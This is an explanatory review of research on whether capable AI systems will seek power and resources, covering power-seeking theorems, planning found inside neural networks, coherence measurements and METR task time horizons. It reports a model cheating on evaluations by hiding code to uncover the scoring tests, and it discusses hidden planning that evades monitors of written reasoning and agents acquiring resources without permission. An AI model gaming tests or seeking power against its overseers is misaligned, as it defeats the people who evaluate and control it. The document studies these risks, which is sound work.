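| Any of ten outcomes, with equal probability | One certain outcome | 58% |
| Any of ten outcomes, with equal probability | Either of two certain outcomes | 34% |

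A plan that could lead to many outcomes has an expected value near the average, so it is rarely very good or very bad. In the last row, the servers still give the agent more plans to choose from, but it usually doesn't acquire the servers. The prediction is therefore strongest for agents that can control what happens after they acquire resources.

Tarsney reaches a related conclusion in a paper that partly responds to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If acquiring a resource extends this range in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept at least a small risk to get it.

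But real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that finds three outcomes good and one bad prefers the first situation, which guarantees a good outcome, to the second, which gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. No ranking of the two situations by power would predict both choices.

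Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes much stronger for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would let them bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty, which is the best an expected-utility maximiser could do. Suppose an agent is sure of a result worth 0.9 if it doesn't seek such power, but gets 1 if it seeks power and succeeds, and 0 if it fails. It should seek power only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it were sure of only 0.3 otherwise, a chance above 30% would be enough. Greater capability can therefore make power-seeking worthwhile by raising the chance of success, while powerful rivals and effective safeguards lower that chance.

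Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he is sceptical of arguments that optimisation will inevitably produce such agents. He also notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power, but thinks an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the agent's preferences. Developers try to make an aversion more likely, however, and the theorems don't establish whether they will succeed.

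### How an AI selects its plans

Some people who worry about AI argue that the danger comes from the plans themselves, whatever the AI is like. They claim that most plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as simulating a human brain on a computer, would also be disastrous for people. In January 2026, Turner argued that this claim depends on assumptions about the AI's psychology, by which he meant anything that affects how it chooses its next action.

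He pointed out that the claim is about most plans that achieve one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most goals. Predicting what an AI will do also requires knowing how likely it is to choose each plan. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed and 990 of them involve taking over other people's computers. An AI that picks a plan at random has a 99% chance of picking one that involves a takeover. An AI that rejects such plans and keeps picking at random will need about 100 attempts on average to find an acceptable one, but it will never choose a plan that involves a takeover.

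The world determines how much an AI gives up by refusing dangerous plans. If the best safe plan has an 80% chance of success and the best dangerous one has a 95% chance, refusing lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points. Whether the AI accepts that loss depends on how it makes decisions. Turner agreed that if no safe plan could succeed, merely trying to succeed would be dangerous. He also left open whether training AI intensively for success tends to produce systems that select dangerous plans. If it does, that would revive the argument from reinforcement learning as a claim about what training does to an AI.

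Turner has also changed his mind about his earlier work. Another researcher had told him online that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, because an optimal policy for the real world would be impossibly complex and very unlike intelligence. Turner replied then that a simplified model was a reasonable place to start, but he later wrote that the criticism was right and that ignoring it was a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting about agents that plan toward internal goals using their own model of the world, but not about policies that are optimal for a reward function.

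### Which parts of the capability argument remain necessary

If Turner and Tadepalli are right, near-optimality is the easiest step of the capability argument to drop. Suppose one agent notices each use for the servers 90% of the time and picks at random among the options it has noticed. It acquires the servers 72% of the time. A second agent always picks the best option it has noticed, but notices each use only 10% of the time. It acquires the servers 14% of the time, about a fifth as often as the first agent, despite its better judgement.

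The prediction still depends on something selecting behaviour for its outcomes. A planner does this by comparing consequences, but training can also do it by rewarding results, so an AI doesn't have to plan to acquire resources. The argument doesn't apply to a system that mainly copies people, or follows rules that don't change with its goal, unless its training or instructions lead it to acquire resources.

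Long horizons also still matter. The agent that looked only 15 steps ahead in the 100-step task never built the tool, although it knew how. An agent that chose at random between working and building throughout might have finished the tool, but usually too late or by accident. To acquire resources reliably for their later benefits, a system has to give weight to those benefits or have learned a habit from training that gave weight to them.

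The agent also has to be able to carry out what it chooses. Near-optimality can still matter when an opportunity is hard to exploit or barely worth taking, because a small mistake then determines whether the attempt is worthwhile.

If we drop the assumption of optimality, the prediction depends more on the agent's goals. We got the 75% in the example by assuming we knew nothing about those goals. Suppose instead that training makes 95% of agents firmly refuse to acquire servers without permission, and the other 5% have random goals. Then only 3.75% of agents will acquire servers without permission, though that is still 37,500 out of a million.

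## Do more capable systems plan more and act more coherently?

A system can acquire resources out of habit, but one that plans far ahead can also find ways to acquire them that its training never rewarded. Researchers can rarely tell from a system's actions alone whether it plans, because good heuristics can produce the same actions. Some have therefore looked for plans inside neural networks, while others have measured whether systems pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable.

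### Telling a plan from a correlated signal

A neural network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Researchers often look for a plan by training a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts something about the network's future behaviour from its current activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that behaviour, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though the model needs no plan to produce them.

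Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations to represent a different future action, then letting the network continue. If those activations hold the network's plan, it should carry out the new plan, including the steps that lead up to the action. If they are only a by-product, its behaviour should stay the same.

Interventions can mislead too. A large change may simply disrupt the network, so researchers compare it with random changes of the same size. A change that has no effect may have been too small, or the network may store the same information elsewhere. Even a successful intervention shows only that the network follows a stored plan, not that it chose the plan by comparing consequences.

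### A network that plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Two research groups studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network learns the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how its moves change the board.

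Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict the direction of the network's box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They then changed the activations their probes read and checked whether the network's actions changed to match.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of prediction (F1 score, out of 100) | Interventions that worked | Interventions that worked, best case |
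|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box push | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's own moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box pushes, the last column counts an intervention as successful if it could redirect the box in any way without obviously getting it stuck. The second and third probes predict fairly well, but changing the activations they read rarely affects what the network does. The network seems to store its plan mainly as a set of box pushes, and the other signals mostly just correlate with that plan.

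Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built simple levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. Changing the agent's activations made it walk the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

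Bush and colleagues could easily redirect the agent's own moves, but Taufeeque and colleagues could not. Their methods may explain the difference. Bush and colleagues used easy levels and marked the whole short route as unused at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and changed only the current square, so the rest of the network's activations may have conflicted with the change.

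It is less certain that the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it appears to form a plan, find that the route is blocked and choose another. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network had learned to gain thinking time by walking in circles before making irreversible pushes. But they found no representation of how good each plan was, and tentatively concluded that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the best.

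Later work found part of a world model inside the network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network extends its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, using connections that encode how each action changes a position. So the network does predict consequences, though the evidence that it compares them is weaker.

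The network in the 2024 study has only 1.29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, while large language models have many billions. Planning therefore doesn't require a large or generally capable system. It may depend more on whether short-sighted moves lead to failure in the training task, as they do in Sokoban. Planning is also unusually easy in Sokoban, because the agent can see the whole board and every move has a predictable effect.

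### Look-ahead that doesn't always decide the move

Leela Chess Zero's network plays strong chess even without a search program, so it might be searching internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy from the position before the first.

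Jenner and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and chose changes that affected Leela's move but barely affected the weaker network's. This made simple heuristics a less likely explanation for the change in Leela's move. Leela's network has separate activations for each square of the board, so they could copy one square's activations at a time from the altered position into the original.

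The network used information about the player's second move when choosing the first. Patching the square where the second move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect from patching any other square not directly involved in the first move or the alteration averaged the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

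*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the player's third and fourth moves, which are the fifth and seventh counting both sides. The fourth seemed to be near the limit of how far the network looks ahead. The paper also found that the network considers more than one line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose another, which is better evidence that it compares lines than the Sokoban studies provide.

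The network's look-ahead varies with the position, though. Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles, most of which began with a move to a square where the opponent could immediately recapture. Their results were weaker on the puzzles that began differently, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

The network sometimes finds the right move but doesn't play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read the move that the network would have chosen at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output didn't. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but later layers favoured safe play, and 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

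Planning and heuristics can therefore coexist in one network, and the heuristics can override the planning. A system may be better at planning than its behaviour suggests, and a change in training that weakened the heuristics might suddenly reveal that ability.

### Language models and rhymes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the first strong evidence of hidden planning in a large language model. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen recount that it had represented the word "rabbit" in advance. When the Anthropic researchers intervened on this representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed, which showed that the model had written the line to reach a planned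 ending.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen3, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They count something as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to that word (backward planning).

In the simplest test, a model completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to anticipate the noun "accountant" to choose "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, while the smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing the representation of the noun made the successful models worse at choosing "an". Strengthening that representation helped the middle-sized models on examples they had failed, so they appear to have an early form of the same mechanism.

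Rhymes were harder for the models. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound that a model represented at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models had some success in planning forwards, but showed little sign of planning backwards by choosing earlier words to fit the rhyme.

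*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote the rhyming word. From this evidence alone, one might conclude that all three models choose their rhymes in advance.

Interventions produced a different result. When Ma and Rui copied in the line-break activations from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Those two models kept using the word at the end of the first line, so they could rhyme well without relying on the information the probe had found.

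The Gemma result also shows why researchers should be careful when interpreting failed interventions. Changing any single attention head, a component that moves information between words, had no measurable effect. Changing the three most relevant heads together had almost none, but changing five made the model switch rhymes 46% of the time.

So planning tends to increase with size within Qwen3, but size doesn't explain the difference between Gemma and the much larger Llama model. All these plans are also short. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the eighth token ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

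These experiments provide little evidence about how far ahead the most capable systems of 2026 can plan. Researchers can rarely examine the inside of commercial models, and a language model that writes its plan down as it reasons needs to hold only the next few words internally, even if the plan covers a month. Hidden planning still matters because people who monitor a model's written reasoning wouldn't see it.

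Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan than text prediction does, because a model's own earlier choices then affect the situations it faces later. This is consistent with the argument about reinforcement learning on long tasks, but neither rhyme study tests it.

### Heuristics and the map of Manhattan

Other researchers have found capable behaviour that seems to depend on many small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, examined how language models do arithmetic and describes the method in its subtitle as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit.

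Such rules can together give an exact answer even though none of them gives it alone. Suppose a model has to add 94 and 64. One rule favours answers from 150 to 159, and another favours answers that end in 8. Only 158 satisfies both. A model with enough rules of this kind could be right most of the time without carrying out the steps taught at school. This finding shows that skill can come from heuristics. But addition doesn't require comparing future actions, so the finding doesn't establish that models use heuristics where planning would help.

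Navigation is a closer test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on taxi routes through Manhattan to predict each turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. Their best network made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its outputs looked very little like Manhattan, and the network's navigation broke down when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the network had no coherent map.

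Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same network. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the activations, at least 90% of the time, when the taxi was there. When they changed the network's representation of the taxi's position to an intersection next to the destination, the network took the right final turn in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could check.

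The network failed because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping sets of activations, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the true position became too weak to stand out. Training rides started nine moves from the destination, but test rides started a median of 32 moves away. Strengthening the position signal restored much of the network's performance. So poor behaviour is weak evidence that a system lacks a model of the world.

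However, the network apparently uses its good model of its world for little or no long-range planning. Beckmann and colleagues found that it favours legal turns that point toward the destination, using what they call a goal compass. When they removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but struggled to reach distant destinations. Following the compass is a heuristic, since it doesn't involve comparing routes.

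*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) describes another test, which gives a trained network a small amount of information about a new task and examines how the network extrapolates. In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if the positions differed in other ways. This shortcut works for predicting the next legal move, but it would work badly for planning, because two positions with the same legal moves now may offer very different opportunities later.

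### The hot-mess hypothesis

Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to remove inconsistencies from their own behaviour. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead, in his hot-mess theory, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal describes their behaviour less well. If he is right, a very capable AI would be less likely to spend years gathering resources for one unintended goal, and more likely to cause accidents by doing things that serve no goal.

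His first evidence was a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But people may judge a company less coherent than an ant simply because it does more things and they know more about its failures.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, replaced these judgements with measurements. The researchers gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into bias, which comes from a tendency to be wrong in the same way, and variance, which comes from differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total error.

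One version of the calculation uses squared differences. If the right answer to a question is A, we write it as 1 for A and 0 for every other answer, and we write each of the model's answers the same way. The error of an attempt is the sum of the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one, which is 0 if the model is right and 2 if it is wrong. The consistent part is the error of the model's average answer, and the varying part is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average.

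Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. Its average answer is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the consistent part of its error is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the total error averages 20% of 2, or 0.4. The varying part is the remaining 0.32.

| The model's answers | Total error | Consistent part | Varying part | Error-incoherence |
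|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 20%, B 80% | 1.6 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 20% |
| A 80%, B 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 80% |
| A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 85% |

Between the second row and the third, the model becomes much more accurate, but its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%. The varying part of the error is the same size in both rows, but it makes up a larger share in the third because the total error is smaller. A model can therefore become more incoherent in this sense while performing better.

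### When errors become less consistent

Hägele and colleagues tested three commercial models that were recent in 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and real software problems. Their clearest finding was that when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, the varying part made up a larger share of their errors.

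Harder questions take longer, and difficulty might explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had more incoherent errors than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because a model that happens to get confused may both reason for longer and answer less predictably. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

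The effect of model size on coherence depended on question difficulty. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions, so their scores moved closer to the best possible even where their remaining errors became more erratic.

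Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their consistent error fell faster than their varying error. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the networks were trained only on steps from the original program, so they had no practice in recovering from their own mistakes, which reinforcement learning would provide.

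Recovering from mistakes matters a lot in long tasks. If each step adds an independent random error of typical size 1, the total error after 100 steps is typically about 10. But if the agent removes half of its accumulated error before each step, the total stays at about 1.2 however long it works.

Averaging several attempts also lowers error-incoherence. For the model in the third row of the table, averaging ten answers would cut the varying part from 0.32 to 0.032 and leave the consistent part at 0.08, so error-incoherence would fall from 80% to 29%. Hägele and colleagues saw the varying part fall this way when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. They point out that an agent often can't average its attempts in the real world, because it can't undo an action and try again. It could still compare several plans before it acts.

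The measure is also weaker evidence about goals than its name suggests. An archer whose arrows scatter around the bullseye has one goal throughout, while a faulty calculator can give the same wrong answer every time without having any goal. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute Amodei's view that models have many motivations.

Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they could measure consistent error only where the right answer was clear, and they don't think the training goals for these tasks were badly wrong. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system may pursue it more consistently. The researchers worry that this kind of error could dominate as models improve.

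### Consistent preferences

Mazeika and colleagues appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences. One test looked for cyclic preferences, like those that keep Omohundro's traveller driving around San Francisco Bay.

A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, this would happen in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are cycles. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1%. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

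These results show that the models' answers are consistent with each other, but many simple rules would pass the same test. A program that always chose the outcome that came first alphabetically would have no cycles in its choices, and a utility function would predict them perfectly. A model might also reproduce an ordering common in human writing, such as that saving more lives is better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across different presentations of the same comparison, which makes superficial rules a less likely explanation. But the models could still be reporting preferences that they wouldn't act on during a task.

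### Using the abilities a model has

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its abilities for a given goal. A model can also do poorly because it lacks the necessary skills, so the paper compares its performance with what its skills imply it could achieve. For example, if tests of a model's separate skills imply that it could score 90 on a task that combines them, but it scores only 60, it isn't fully goal-directed by this measure, even if every other model scores lower.

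Most of the tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't fully goal-directed. This matters for near-optimality because a system can score lower than its own abilities allow. But combining skills may itself be a skill, and a model that lacked it would look unwilling when it was actually unable. A model may also be pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent fails because it lacks ability or because it isn't goal-directed. It therefore varies the task in controlled ways and probes the agent's activations for information about the goal. The agent did worse on harder tasks and was distracted by irrelevant features that looked like goals. It coped well with changes that didn't affect difficulty and with tasks that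 involved instrumental goals. That is some evidence that an agent can pursue something as a means to an end, although the means were built into the task.

### Why these findings are compatible

A keen amateur chess player always prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss, so their preferences contain no cycles. They blunder differently in each game, so most of their error is variance. They play below their ability when tired, so they aren't fully goal-directed. Practice might make their blunders rarer, and the remaining ones less predictable, without changing what they want.

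The studies of language models can all be right because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices are consistent with each other, Hägele and colleagues measured how its errors vary, and Everitt and colleagues measured how much of its ability it uses. None of them measured how far ahead a model plans, and a model can be perfectly consistent while considering only the near future.

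For a prediction about resources, the size of a system's errors matters more than whether they are consistent or erratic. An agent that falls 5% short of the best score in a different way each time is still within 10% of optimal, which requires building the tool in the 100-step task. Erratic errors do more harm when a strategy needs many steps in a row to go right. If each of the ten building steps has an independent 5% chance of ruining the tool, the agent finishes it only 60% of the time. Even then, building the tool immediately yields more on average than ignoring it (144 units versus 100), assuming every failure wastes ten steps and the agent never tries again.

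## How long and how reliably can current systems pursue a task?

Building the tool in the earlier example takes ten steps. Winning a paying customer or getting access to a company's servers may take hundreds, and one mistake can end the attempt. So a system that plans well may still fail to carry out its plans. The best-known evidence on how far current systems get is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate.

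### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought the gains came mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organisation updates as it tests new models, describes the procedure:

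1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, using tools that METR provides. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating.
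3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>), where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

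The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task must be one connected piece of work, so 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. The professionals start with little knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by somebody who knows the code well.

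### The figures to November 2026

The figures below for GPT models and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which took them from METR's chart. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took it from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
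| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

METR's estimates for a single model have changed with its methods. It gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks, and 5 hours 20 minutes when METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January. In March it corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and brought Opus 4.5 back to about 4.9 hours. These changes are small compared with the interval around the estimate.

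The intervals widened in 2026 because models had begun to solve the hardest tasks. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bound the model's ability from both sides. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems, which left little to limit the estimate from above. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contains few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to guess how long those take people. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

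METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

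The update also included work that calls for judgement, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing between long-range strategies is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program that a test can check.

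### What could be wrong with the figures

Cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic control software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. METR concluded that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

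Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks of a certain length, but cheats on 20 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure. On the curve for Opus 4.5, success falls from 60% to 50% when task length doubles, and to 40% when it doubles again. The choice of scoring rule would therefore change the model's horizon fourfold.

The human timings are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that many people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves, because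 the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal multiples of task length may not add equal difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody has measured how difficulty grows with length for tasks that take months, so it is risky to extend the line on METR's chart that far.

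### From reliable steps to reliable tasks

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it has about an even chance of completing a 69-step task, since 0.99<sup>69</sup> is about 0.5. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, 6,931. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to detect in a short test, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. This is one reason steady progress on single steps can produce exponential growth in the length of tasks an agent can complete.

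If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of success at length t is 0.5<sup>t/h</sup>, where h is its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon should then be 32% of h. On METR's original set of tasks, however, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, only 9% of its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The table compares METR's curve, calculated from these two horizons, with the curve for a constant failure rate.

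| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 92% | 77% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 71% | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 25% | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 succeeds less often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, but more often on long ones. The last two rows of the table suggest that agents don't become more likely to fail as they go on working, although the low 80% horizon could be read that way. If the failure rate rose during a task, success would fall faster than the constant-rate prediction in the middle column.

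A likelier explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit a model. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose half the tasks in a set suit a model and half don't, and its 50% horizon is 100 hours on the first half and one hour on the second. Even if the failure rate is constant within each half, the 50% horizon for the whole set is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is 44 minutes, or 15% as long. Errors in the human timings similarly make the success rate fall more gradually with task length, because some hard tasks are misclassified as short.

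So the gap reveals little about why an agent fails, but it matters to anyone who has to rely on one. A person who needs Opus 4.5 to succeed four times in five must give it tasks about a tenth as long as the headline figure. Trying again may not help either. GPT-5 never solves about a third of the tasks that are around two hours long, so even unlimited attempts and a perfect checker would raise its success rate on them only to about two-thirds.

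METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because the estimate would depend heavily on the method. For Opus 4.5, the fitted curve gives about 7 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about 4 minutes. An agent that plans to acquire something its supervisors would object to may need reliability near 99%, since it could lose its access after one visible failure. A 50% chance of success is enough when failure has no consequences, as when an agent applies for free computing credits.

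Newer models are still inconsistent on some professional work. According to an OpenAI figure reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be 91% if every question were equally hard, or 62.5% if it always got the same questions right and the rest wrong.

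### Success on real work

Agents appear less capable in companies' records of their own work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help.

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied greatly with the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

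The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures like these to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference comes from the people used for comparison, since an expert in a particular field may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers METR hires. Naam argues that this can't explain the whole difference, and that real work is messier than a benchmark. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of automatic tests.

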